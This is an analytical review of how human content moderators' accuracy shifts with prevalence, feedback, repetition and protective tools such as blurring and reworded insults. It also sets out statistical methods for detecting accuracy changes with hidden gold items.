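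*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect, while their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. The true effect may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts and the team obtained usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less affected than novices, so experience may not protect labelers either.

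Raising the threshold is a sensible response if the aim is to be right as often as possible. In the signal detection model, the cutoff that gives the most correct answers is

c* = (1 / d′) × ln[(1 − p) / p]

where p is the share of harmful items. With half the items harmful, c* is 0. At the drivers' 4%, it is about 1.26, so the 0.75 by which they raised their thresholds was about 60% of the way to the ideal. The hypothetical labeler from the first section has a d′ of 2.93 and a queue that is 10% harmful. She would agree with her auditor most often at a c of 0.75, but would then miss 24% of the harmful items. This is why her accuracy rose along with her threshold in the earlier example. If a platform considered a miss nine times as costly as a false alarm, the best cutoff for this queue would be back at 0.

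### Feedback and the direction of the shift

When their targets became rare, Levari's students said "yes" more readily and the drivers said "yes" less readily. Feedback appears to be the main reason for the difference. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that people who were told after every answer whether they were right raised their threshold for saying "yes" as targets became rare. People who got no feedback tended to lower it, though less reliably.

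Caruso and colleagues suggest why. When people get feedback, most of it confirms a correct "no", so they learn that targets are scarce. Without feedback, they have only their own long run of "no" answers to go on, and they may start to suspect that they are overlooking something.

Withholding feedback doesn't always reverse the effect. Drivers who got no feedback missed 26.6% of hazards when hazards were rare and 23.6% when they were common, a difference that was not significant. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a similar result among 803 users of an image-labeling app, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, thresholds were clearly higher when 20% of the photographs showed melanoma than when 50% did. Without feedback, they were slightly but not significantly lower at 20% (0.31 against 0.34). Categories seem more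 likely to widen when they are vague, such as "unethical" or "hateful", than when a test such as a biopsy could settle the answer.

Moderators get something between these conditions. A trainee may learn at once whether her label was right, while a moderator on the live queue usually hears later, from an auditor, about a sample of her decisions. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that summary feedback after a block of items enlarges the shift, but all six estimates came from one publication. What the feedback covers may also matter. When drivers heard only about the hazards they had missed, the low-prevalence effect shrank, and they missed 25.6% of rare hazards and 16.1% of common ones. Moderators may instead hear mainly about wrong removals, because users appeal against removals, while a moderator may never hear about a threat she wrongly approved. That would raise her threshold for labeling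 content harmful.

Feedback from training could also affect labels after training ends. In Wolfe's study, people judged photographs in blocks of 80, and feedback in one block changed their thresholds in the next. They were more reluctant to say "melanoma" after a block in which it was rare and more willing to say it after a block in which it was common, whatever the next block contained. The shift was small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. It did not fade within the next block and was still present after hours or days. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block.

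New labelers have to learn what violations look like, so trainers have a good reason to use practice sets with plenty of them. But a trainee who practices with instant feedback on a set that is half harmful may then apply too low a threshold for harm to a queue where 2% of items are harmful, and remove too much for a while. Wolfe raises this possibility for training in general, but says it needs testing in settings where training and the real task differ.

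### Repeated claims seem truer

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested for this effect in 199 moderators at TaskUs, most of them in India and the Philippines. Several of the researchers worked for TaskUs.

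During their shifts, moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of 48 headlines, including the 16 they had already seen. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines and 45.3% of the new ones to be true, a difference of 3.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 7.1%. The paper's abstract describes the 7.1% as an increase in belief in false claims, but that figure combines true and false headlines.

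Repetition raised ratings by about the same amount for true and false headlines, roughly 0.10 on a six-point scale. The gap in ratings between true and false headlines was 0.66, so moderators could still tell them apart about as well as before. They became more willing to call any familiar headline true, which resembles a change of threshold. Among claims she had seen before, a moderator removing misinformation would therefore miss more false ones and wrongly remove fewer true ones.

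The effect is small, but it came from a single earlier viewing, and a moderator may see a viral rumor dozens of times. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that the effect grows with repetition. They also cite a news report in which former moderators said the material had led them to doubt aspects of the Holocaust.

A second experiment, with 239 other TaskUs moderators, tested a remedy. One group first rated headlines for interest, as before, and the other first rated them for accuracy. In the interest group, repetition raised accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.09. Rating accuracy first changed this effect by −0.15, so repeated false headlines seemed slightly less accurate than new ones. The uncertainty interval for this change, from −0.28 to −0.02, barely excludes zero, but the result is more convincing because the team had found nearly the same change in surveys of 997 people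 in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Warning people is less useful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant difference between studies that warned participants that some statements might be false and studies that did not.

This remedy suggests which moderators are most at risk. Moderators in a misinformation queue already have to ask whether each claim is accurate, and that may protect them. Moderators who check the same posts for nudity or threats have no reason to think about whether the posts are true, much like the group that rated interest. Over months, they could come to believe a false rumor about a minority, and then judge it more leniently after a transfer to the hate speech queue.

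None of the headlines were violent or hateful, so the experiments don't show whether repetition changes judgments of harm. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pillai, Fazio and Effron in which repeated descriptions of wrongdoing seemed more true and less unethical. If that holds for labelers, the effect would be hard to distinguish from habituation.

### Mostly benign and mostly harmful queues

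These findings predict different errors depending on the mix of items and on whether labelers learn the right answer after each decision.

| | Mostly benign queue | Mostly harmful queue |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every label | Threshold rises, so more misses | Threshold falls, so more false alarms |
| No feedback | Threshold steady or lower, so more false alarms on borderline items | Threshold steady or higher, so more misses on borderline items |
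| Familiar false claims | More misses | More misses |

The predictions for mostly harmful queues are extrapolations. Caruso and colleagues compared prevalences of 1–30% with prevalences of 40–60%, and blue dots never made up more than 50% of the dots in Levari's experiment. The same effects should appear when acceptable items are the rare category, but this would need testing in queues that are 80% or 90% harmful.

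Moderators get too little feedback to fit clearly into either of the first two rows. For a rule about visible features, such as a ban on weapons for sale, a benign queue probably leads to extra misses or no change. For a rule about hatefulness, the two effects may partly cancel out or one may outweigh the other, and the shift could go in opposite directions for two labelers with different auditors. If those shifts were equal in size, a company that averaged the two labelers' thresholds would see no change.

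Moderators who work through a mostly harmful queue without feedback could also look desensitized, because they would flag fewer moderate insults even if their emotional reactions had not weakened.

### When a filter changes the mix

Platforms change the mix of items reviewers see whenever they adjust their filtering software. If the software removes clear violations automatically, reviewers see a larger share of benign items. If it instead approves everything it classifies as harmless and sends reviewers only suspicious items, they see a larger share of harmful ones.

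Suppose a filter removes the 80 most obvious of the 100 harmful items in the hypothetical labeler's batch of 1,000. That leaves 920 items, of which 20 (about 2.2%) are harmful. At that prevalence, the cutoff that maximizes agreement is 0.55 higher. If she moves 60% of the way, as the drivers did, her threshold rises by 0.33. If she gets no feedback and widens her idea of harm instead, her threshold could fall, and the last column is based on an assumed drop of 0.33.

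| | Same threshold (c = 0.18) | Threshold rises (c = 0.51) | Threshold falls (c = −0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items missed, out of 20 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Acceptable items removed, out of 900 | 45 | 22 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 97.3% | 90.6% |

Accuracy is again highest where she misses the most harmful items. The table holds her ability to tell harmful from acceptable items constant, but the filter has removed the easy violations and left her the subtle ones, so her d′ and hit rate would fall even if she judged items exactly as before. A manager who saw that decline a month after installing the filter, while the team was complaining of exhaustion, could easily blame the exhaustion.

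The shift could also happen quickly. Wolfe describes an earlier search experiment in which people's thresholds followed a changing prevalence with a lag of two to three dozen items, which is around ten minutes of work at the Indian moderators' pace. A software update that changed the prevalence at noon might therefore change the afternoon's labels, and a graph of the day would look as if moderators had grown tired.

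Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changed the mix of items in a real moderation queue and measured the effect on moderators' thresholds. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) simulates a queue of user reports on Reddit and counts how many toxic reports each moderator sees. But it gives every simulated moderator the same toxicity threshold of 0.5, so it can't show whether exposure changes judgment.

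A platform could run the missing experiment by adding benign items it has already decided to the queues of a random half of its moderators for a week, then comparing both halves on the same borderline posts. It should start with a spam queue, where upsetting material couldn't explain a shift in threshold. Testing moderators after a rest day would separate the causes less clearly. Fatigue should ease after a day off, but the shifts Wolfe measured lasted for days, and desensitization may last too.

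Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, may correct rising thresholds. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which such bursts made people more willing to report rare targets afterward, even once the feedback had stopped. In a queue of violent videos, however, a burst would mean showing moderators more violence than the platform needs them to review.

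## Experiments that make the material less upsetting and measure accuracy

Unlike a survey, an experiment could establish whether distress causes a labeler's mistakes, by making the work less upsetting for some people than for others and scoring everyone's labels. Researchers have come close to this while testing tools meant to protect moderators, such as blurred images and reworded insults. Several of them recorded accuracy as well as mood because they worried that the tools would make moderation worse.

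The difficulty is that most of these tools reduce distress by hiding part of the item. A blurred photograph of a stabbing is less horrible, but it is also harder to recognize. A tool's effect on accuracy is therefore roughly a sum:

change in accuracy = effect of lower distress + effect of missing information + effect of extra time or effort

An experiment usually measures only the tool's net effect on accuracy. If being calmer raises labelers' accuracy by three percentage points and the missing information lowers it by three, the tool will seem to make no difference.

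### Blurred and gray images

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested gray and blurred images with moderators on real review queues at Google. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either gray images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. They could switch a gray image back to color, or unblur an image by moving the mouse over it. Positive feelings rose with gray images and fell with blurred ones, which the moderators found irritating. Negative feelings did not change in either group.

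Later papers give conflicting accounts of the effect on accuracy. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) says that blurring reduced it, while moderators who saw gray images still flagged the most violent ones effectively. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says that neither change compromised performance. Either result would be hard to interpret because everyone saw the ordinary images first, so a harder batch or a new policy in the second two weeks would have looked like an effect of the tool.

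Das and colleagues compared six designs, each used by different workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Every worker sorted nine images into sex and nudity, graphic content, safe content or "other", with three images from each of the first three categories. In two designs the blur was fixed, at medium or strong. In three others the image started out strongly blurred, and workers could reduce the blur with a slider, click to clear small areas permanently, or hover over an area to clear it for a moment. Afterward, workers rated statements about how the job would make them feel.

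| Design | Accuracy compared with clear images | Would feel emotionally drained by the work |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

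Similarly few people expected to feel drained with the strong fixed blur and with the hover design, but accuracy was 27 points lower with the fixed blur, so that loss must come mainly from missing information. The click design barely changed accuracy, but it had the highest share of people who expected to feel drained, probably because of all the clicking.

Comparing the hover design with clear images comes closest to testing the effect of distress. Hovering let people see whatever they needed, and those who used it scored significantly lower on expected exhaustion than those who saw clear images. If distress had been causing many errors, the hover group should also have been more accurate, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

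This is weak evidence against an effect. The percentages in the table are consistent with groups of 30 to 38 people, and each image counted for 11 points of a person's score. If workers typically got 90% right, the comparison would have a margin of error of about five points either way. The statements were also about how people would feel in such a job, and the hover design did not change their negative mood after the task. Das and colleagues ran many comparisons, so a few differences would look significant by chance.

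The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the category they had chosen, and they had removed ambiguous images beforehand. A worker who called a nude photograph "graphic content" was marked wrong, although a platform might remove it under either category. The researchers also asked whether the image belonged on Facebook, but workers had no policy to apply and used their own judgment. The study therefore provides little evidence about borderline images, where blurring probably reduces accuracy more because the decision depends on small details.

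The Flinders University group found that simulated moderation upset people whether the images were clear, gray or blurred, and it also measured accuracy. It randomly assigned 309 Mechanical Turk workers to see clear, gray or blurred versions of the same 32 images. Nearly everyone in earlier samples had judged 14 of these images to break the rules. Of those 14, people flagged an average of 13.56 in the clear group, 13.43 in the gray group and 13.45 in the blurred group, or about 96% to 97% in each.

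It would have been hard for the groups to differ on this measure. The researchers had already replaced or sharpened blurred images that pilot participants couldn't identify. They had also excluded 15 people who got more than three of the 14 images wrong, and 40 who made a mistake on images that broke no rule. Both exclusions were planned in advance and make sense in a study of mood, since careless participants add noise, but they removed the least accurate people. The researchers describe this check as exploratory and the score as only a proxy for accuracy.

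In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose clear images, and half of those said they wanted to make accurate decisions. Those who chose a filter mostly wanted to make the images less upsetting. They believed their choice had helped, but their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as everyone else's, and they found their intrusive memories more distressing. Because people who dread graphic images are more likely to choose a filter, this comparison can't show what the filter does. The experiment does suggest that a moderator with an accuracy target may leave a protective tool switched off.

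Showing images in gray is probably the better way to separate the effect of distress on accuracy from the effect of lost information, at least under some labeling rules. Color hardly matters for recognizing nudity, so a change in accuracy there would be easier to attribute to mood than a change in telling blood from another spilled liquid, where color matters more.

### Softened insults and hidden targets

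Hateful text upsets people through its meaning, which a filter can't blur without changing what the labeler has to judge. Park and colleagues tried softening such text with software that covered the target of a comment, such as "women", with a gray block and used a language model to reword offensive expressions more mildly. For example, it replaced Korea's "downfall" with an "embarrassing moment".

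The 80 participants were Korean speakers with an average age of 24, and 11 had moderated online communities. The team divided them into four groups of 20. One group saw the original text, one saw comments with the target hidden, and one saw reworded insults. The fourth saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original words. Each person decided whether to delete or keep 100 news comments, half of them hateful, and rated how severe each one was.

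The reference labels came from an existing dataset that the researchers had rechecked. The share of acceptable comments that each group deleted does not appear in the paper, but it can be calculated from the group's accuracy and the share of hateful comments it deleted.

| | Original text | Target hidden | Insults reworded | Both, with option to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
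| Mood, before and after (−24 to 24, higher is better) | 12.00, 1.95 | 10.65, 2.70 | 10.35, 0.20 | 10.35, −0.30 |
| Fatigue, before and after (higher is worse) | 2.60, 9.05 | 2.25, 6.20 | 2.80, 8.35 | 3.75, 10.50 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Acceptable comments deleted (calculated) | 4% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

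All three softened versions made the comments seem significantly less severe, but people's mood and fatigue worsened by similar amounts in every group. Yet 75% of the people who saw reworded insults agreed that the rewording had helped protect their wellbeing, so researchers who measured only opinions of the tool would have concluded that it worked.

Park and colleagues suggest that the extra effort may have offset the benefit. People who saw reworded insults took about 40% longer, and many tried to work out the original wording. Similarly, the Flinders participants reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details in blurred images. A moderator with 15 to 20 seconds per item may not have time for this, so the tool could reduce accuracy more in a real queue than it did in the experiment.

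According to the paper's abstract, the tool slightly increased recall (the hit rate), but the differences in recall were not statistically significant (p = 0.173). People who could reveal the original words deleted nine more of every hundred hateful comments than people who saw the original text, but also about nine more of every hundred acceptable ones. Based on group averages, sensitivity (d′) was about 2.1 and the threshold (c) about 0.7 for the original text, compared with about 1.7 and 0.3 for the version with the option to reveal.

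These values are rough because people in the same group varied widely. With the original text, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. Still, the pattern looks more like a lower threshold for deleting comments than better judgment. One participant who saw reworded insults said she often imagined the worst version of a comment and deleted it for that reason.

People who saw softened text and could reveal the original words rated hateful comments as milder than people who saw the original text, but deleted more of them. Softening can therefore make comments seem less severe without making people less likely to delete them, at least when they know the text has been softened and correct for it.

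Hiding the target seems to have made some comments impossible to judge. Participants said that calling someone incompetent could be a fair opinion or an attack, depending on who it was about. Others had kept comments in which the hidden target was named with a slur, such as one for Japanese people, and wanted to delete them once they saw the full text. This fits the group's lower accuracy and recall, though both could also be due to chance.

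In *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, Jafari and Allan replaced the targets of comments with fictional characters. In their harmless example, a complaint that bakers ruin bread recipes becomes one about hobbits and lembas bread. They recruited 25 university students who were women, Muslims or members of the LGBTQ community. Each student labeled 40 comments in four sets of ten, two in the original wording and two with substitutions. Half of the comments were about the student's own group.

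Substitution lowered the students' distress ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.54 to 0.46 for comments about the student's own group and from 0.57 to 0.42 for other comments. But accuracy also fell, from 83% to 72%. That is lower than the 80% a student would have scored by calling every comment hateful, since eight of every ten were hateful according to the reference labels.

The abstract claims that substitution reduces distress "while maintaining moderation efficacy", which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 11 points. Accuracy on comments about other groups fell from 82% to 69%. Because this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), the paper concludes that students labeled with similar accuracy. In such a small sample, the drop is only weak evidence of a loss, but the lack of significance doesn't show that the loss was negligible.

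Some of the lost accuracy may come from the reference labels, because Jafari and Allan scored each altered comment against the label of the original. One altered comment reads "How awful. You're shape-shifter AND a sorceress?!" The original may have insulted someone for belonging to two real groups, but a student who labels the altered version harmless is arguably right, since it attacks nobody who exists.

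Jafari and Allan also gave 6,161 comments to five language models. On the altered text, their average accuracy fell from 80% to 64% when the prompt described the target, and from 78% to 57% when it didn't. Lower distress doesn't explain the models' drop, so the substitution must have removed information or changed the correct answer, and it probably did the same for the students. If lower distress also made the students more accurate, that gain was smaller than the loss from the substitution.

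### Changing the mood and leaving the item alone

An intervention that doesn't alter the item avoids this problem. *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested the effect of showing pictures during breaks. The study recruited 387 people with moderation experience through Mechanical Turk. Each judged 200 invented social media posts, with a 30-second break after every 20. During the breaks, 126 people saw baby animals, 123 saw landscapes and 138 saw no pictures. Everyone judged the same posts, so if the pictures had reduced distress, the study would have provided a clean comparison of accuracy.

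The pictures did not reduce distress. Cook and colleagues conclude that negative emotions build up over a career and probably cancel most of the benefit, since people who had moderated for longer had worse experiences. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) describe the result more strongly in *No Evidence of Protection*, saying that the pictures increased stress and distress. They repeat Cook and colleagues' suggestion that the pictures set off compassion fatigue.

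Positive pictures, such as those of puppies, could improve accuracy by making people more careful, even if they felt no less upset. Cook and colleagues cite research in which cute images made people more careful and attentive, and they expected that this might make moderators slower but more accurate. Their hypotheses were about stress and distress, and accuracy was only a possible side effect.

What people see during breaks may matter more with other material. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people annotated videos of car accidents, and seeing scenic landscapes and baby animals during breaks reduced their negative emotions. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy on blurred or grayed videos was close to accuracy on unaltered ones, and that participants considered a cartoon effect helpful against negative emotions. The two studies differ in material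 and in participants' experience, so it's unclear which difference explains the opposite results for breaks.

McDonough and colleagues, from the same Flinders group, tested a mental technique that guides for journalists recommend. They asked 100 people to imagine a thick pane of bulletproof glass between themselves and each image, while 102 others got no such instruction. Both groups judged 32 images in the simulated moderation task. There was good reason to expect a benefit, because in a meta-analysis of 100 studies, techniques that create psychological distance from an upsetting event had a medium effect on emotions (0.52 standard deviations).

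Imagining the glass made no detectable difference to the number of intrusive memories, how troubling they were, anxiety or mood. The study was designed to detect effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Accuracy was not a key outcome, but participants gave a verdict on every image and the data are published, so the labels may still be worth comparing. Since the glass didn't detectably reduce distress, a difference in accuracy would more likely mean that imagining it was distracting.

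### Whether distress fell and accuracy rose together

None of these studies showed reliably lower distress and reliably higher accuracy in the same group.

| Intervention | Items per person | Distress or mood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray images, Google moderators | Two weeks of work | Positive feelings rose, negative unchanged | No improvement in later papers' accounts |
| Blur with hover, Das and colleagues | 9 | Lower expected exhaustion | Almost unchanged |
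| Fixed blur or gray, Flinders group | 32 | No difference | Almost unchanged |
| Hidden target, Park and colleagues | 100 | No reliable difference | 4 points lower, not significant |
| Reworded insults, Park and colleagues | 100 | No reliable difference | 1 point higher, not significant |
| Fictional targets, Jafari and Allan | 40 | Lower | 11 points lower |

These experiments don't rule out an effect of distress on accuracy. The reworded insults and the Flinders filters didn't lower distress, so those experiments couldn't test whether lowering it improves accuracy. Where distress fell because the target disappeared, the loss of information could have hidden a gain in accuracy. Only the hover design reduced a measure of strain and kept nearly all the information available, but it measured accuracy too coarsely to detect a gain of a few points.

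The results are evidence against a very large effect. If distress commonly caused labelers to misjudge, for example, a fifth of clearly harmful images, people shown unblurred images should have done noticeably worse than those who could hover. None of these experiments could have detected a small effect, such as the 0.4 points estimated from burnout research.

### How large an effect the experiments could miss

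Park and colleagues tested a group of 20, which is too small to rule out sizable effects. Accuracy was the same with the original text as with the option to reveal, but given how much people varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to 7 points better. Hiding the target might have lowered accuracy by as much as 12 points or raised it by as much as 4. The option to reveal might have lowered recall by as much as 8 points or raised it by as much as 26. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only if the difference is at least 10 or 11 points.

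At 1,500 items a shift, a seven-point drop in accuracy would add 105 wrong labels a day, so an employer could not safely adopt the tool just because its effect was not statistically significant.

Detecting a one-point difference with the same kind of people would take about 2,260 per group, because scores in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 12 points. Trained moderators who all work close to a 95% target have scores that vary less. If their standard deviation were two points, about 63 per group would be enough, provided that each person labeled enough items for the score to be that precise. Testing each person under both conditions, in random order, would reduce the number further.

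Trained moderators would also make different mistakes from Park's participants, who agreed with the reference labels about 79% of the time, far below what employers require. Many of the participants' errors probably came from not knowing the policy, and distress can't lower the accuracy of guesses much.

The sessions were also short. Nine images or 100 comments are a small part of a shift, and Park's control group finished in 18 minutes on average, before the point at which Mackworth's observers began to perform worse. Sessions this short can measure the immediate effect of upsetting material, but not the effect of months of poor sleep, intrusive memories or emotional exhaustion, which may be the main way distress reduces accuracy. A tool that has no benefit in 20 minutes could still prevent symptoms from developing over a year, and a tool that helps on the first day might lose its effect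 as people get used to it.

### A cleaner comparison

Researchers could separate the effects of distress from those of missing information by changing what moderators see before a test and keeping the test the same. Half of the moderators would review violent videos for an hour, and the other half would review equally difficult videos on a topic such as copyright violations. Both groups would then label the same 200 comments, in random order and with the same time for each. The comments would include clear violations and borderline cases, and experts would set the reference labels beforehand. If the moderators who had watched violence had a lower d′ or a different c, missing information couldn't explain the difference.

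The same method would work for testing a protective tool. Half the participants would review violent videos in gray and half in color, then everyone would label the same unaltered items. The researchers would need to measure mood just before the test, because if the tool hadn't reduced distress by then, the results couldn't show how reducing distress affects accuracy. They should also match the share of violations in the two queues to rule out a prevalence effect.

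This comparison tests people on calmer items, so it would miss errors that labelers make because they look away from an upsetting one, such as a video of a beating. To find those errors, researchers could put the evidence that decides the label in the least upsetting part of a video, such as a caption showing that the footage comes from a news report and is therefore allowed. They could then compare labels for a gruesome version and a mild version with the same caption. More errors on the gruesome version would suggest that people had stopped looking before they reached the caption.

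## Finding changes in accuracy with gold items

An employer can look for changes in a labeler's accuracy without running an experiment, by hiding gold items in her ordinary queue and comparing her answers over hours and weeks. Companies also audit decisions afterward. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes weekly audits of a sample of reviewers' decisions, and audits of the auditors too. But auditors read the same kind of material as the people they check, and *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) raises the same concerns about auditors' judgment and bias as about labelers'. Experts settle the answer to a gold item beforehand, and hundreds of labelers can then answer it, which makes it possible to tell whether errors come from a hard item or a tired labeler.

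### Building and placing the items

To make gold items, a team first has to collect recent items from the real queue and have several experts label each one separately. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives two criteria for choosing which of these to use. The answer should be certain, because a question that splits opinion evenly can't show whether a labeler thought about it or guessed. The gold items should also have the same format and distribution as the other items, so that labelers treat them the same way.

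Gold items should have definite answers and be as difficult as the items in the queue. These criteria conflict when labelers review harmful content, because throwing out every doubtful item leaves a gold set that is easier than the queue. But a difficult item can still have a definite answer, and such items belong in the set. For example, a veiled insult may fool a third of labelers even though three experts can settle its label by reading the policy closely.

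The set then has to be balanced across five policy areas, two answers (harmful or acceptable) and two levels of difficulty, which makes 20 kinds of item. If 5% of a shift of 1,500 items is gold, a labeler sees about nine gold items an hour, or 75 a day, which is fewer than four of each kind. At 19 seconds each, the gold items take about 24 minutes of the shift.

If the gold set copied a queue in which 10% of items are harmful, only seven or eight of the 75 would be harmful, too few to estimate the hit rate. Making half of the gold items harmful solves this but raises the share of harmful items in the queue from 10% to 12%, or from 2% to 4.4% in a queue that starts at 2%. This could lower the labeler's threshold, since people flag more readily when targets are more common. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that the share of targets shifted the threshold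 in a baggage-screening task.

Airports use this effect on purpose. Threat image projection software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags, partly to make threats less rare. It records whether the screener notices and shows her the result at once. A moderation company that wants to measure accuracy without changing it should record the answers and give no feedback, because feedback also shifts labelers' thresholds. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes the opposite approach, in which workers who mark faces in photographs learn after each gold item what they missed. This is useful for training, but it changes the accuracy being measured.

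Finally, the software places the gold items at random, for example by giving every position in the queue a 5% chance of being gold. The number per hour then varies, usually between about 4 and 15. Fixed positions would let labelers learn when to be careful, and if all the gold came in the first hour, it wouldn't measure accuracy in the seventh. The order of the gold items should also be random and different for each labeler. If experts add their hardest examples to the end of the list and everyone works through it from the top, accuracy will fall during the shift even among labelers who aren't tired.

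### Estimating d′ and c by time window

For each window, such as an hour or a week, the analyst counts hits and false alarms on the gold items, computes H and F, and converts them to sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) with the formulas from the first section. The estimates are only as good as the counts behind them. Their standard errors are roughly

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ φ(z(F))²) ]

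SE(c) = ½ × SE(d′)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable gold items and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the hypothetical labeler who flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of acceptable ones, with half the gold harmful, this gives:

| Window | Gold items | Standard error of d′ | Standard error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler, one hour | 9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| One labeler, one shift | 75 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
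| One labeler, six shifts | 450 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 200 labelers, the same hour of one day | 1,875 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

An hourly d′ for one person is too imprecise to use, since an error of 1.3 is almost half of her d′ of 2.93. Even over a full shift, with 38 acceptable gold items and a false-alarm rate of 5%, there is about a one in seven chance that she makes no false alarms. Her d′ would then be infinite, because z(0) is minus infinity. Analysts usually add half an error to the count and one item to the total before converting to z-scores. This keeps d′ finite but pulls extreme scores toward the middle, so adding up the counts over a longer window first is better.

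Gold items need to include acceptable content for these methods to work. Airport systems often record only whether screeners catch or miss threats, so Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

### Modeling errors over a shift

Cutting a shift into windows wastes information and ignores differences between people and between items. A mixed-effects logistic model uses each answer separately:

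log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × (hours since last break) + worker effect + item effect

Here p is the chance that the labeler gets this gold item right. The worker effect allows some people to be more accurate than others, and the item effect allows some items to be harder. The model is "mixed" because it treats these effects as draws from a bell curve but estimates β₀ and β₁ as single numbers. If β₁ is −0.19, a labeler who starts at 95% accuracy falls to 90% after four hours without a break.

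Random placement makes β₁ interpretable, because the model can subtract an item's difficulty only if different people saw that item at different points in their shifts. Time since the last break also has to vary separately from the time of day, because the queue may contain different material at night.

Correctness alone mixes d′ and c, so a related model predicts whether she flags the item:

z[P(flag)] = −(c₀ + c₁ × hours) + (d₀ + d₁ × hours) × s + worker effect + item effect

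where s is +½ for harmful gold and −½ for acceptable gold. A positive c₁ means that her threshold rises during the session, and a negative d₁ means that she is losing the ability to tell the two kinds apart.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, fitted a logistic model of this kind to four months of airport data. European rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a stretch, but 22 screeners in the study could continue for up to an hour. Their hit rate on planted threats stayed level under light and average workloads and fell only when bags came quickly. The paper prints the coefficient for the interaction between time and workload as positive, which would mean the opposite and is probably a misprint. Screeners also sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, which suggests that their threshold for flagging a bag rose,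 although the data don't show which flagged bags were harmless.

Differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in hits, while time, workload, date and hour of the day together explained under 2%. The model had no item effects. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired (the average session was 35 minutes), so the later minutes came disproportionately from people who felt fine. Moderators mostly can't stop when they're tired, so a similar study of them might find a steeper decline. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez in which detection of planted threats fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute. The moderators in India handle about three items a minute.

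### How many gold items a comparison needs

The number of gold items needed in each of two windows, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 gold items in each period. One labeler needs six shifts to answer that many, so comparing her accuracy before and after takes about 12 shifts.

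| Fall in accuracy | Gold items in each window | Shifts per window for one labeler | Labelers needed to compare the first and last two hours of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 6 | 23 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 | 14 | 56 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,150 | 109 | 435 |
| 95% to 94.6% | 48,300 | 644 | 2,580 |

The last row shows the 0.4-point loss that the burnout research suggested for a moderately exhausted moderator. An employer couldn't detect a loss this small in one person's gold answers, because her exhaustion would have to stay at the same level for more than two years on each side of the comparison. A large company could detect it across its workforce.

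Gold items from a single shift can reveal only a large drop in one labeler's accuracy. Comparing the first half of the shift with the second, at about 37 gold items each, gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to about 72%. Pooling the same shift across 23 people would detect a fall to 90%, but the result would describe labelers in general rather than any one person. A pooled fall of two points could mean that everyone got slightly worse or that a quarter of the team fell by eight points.

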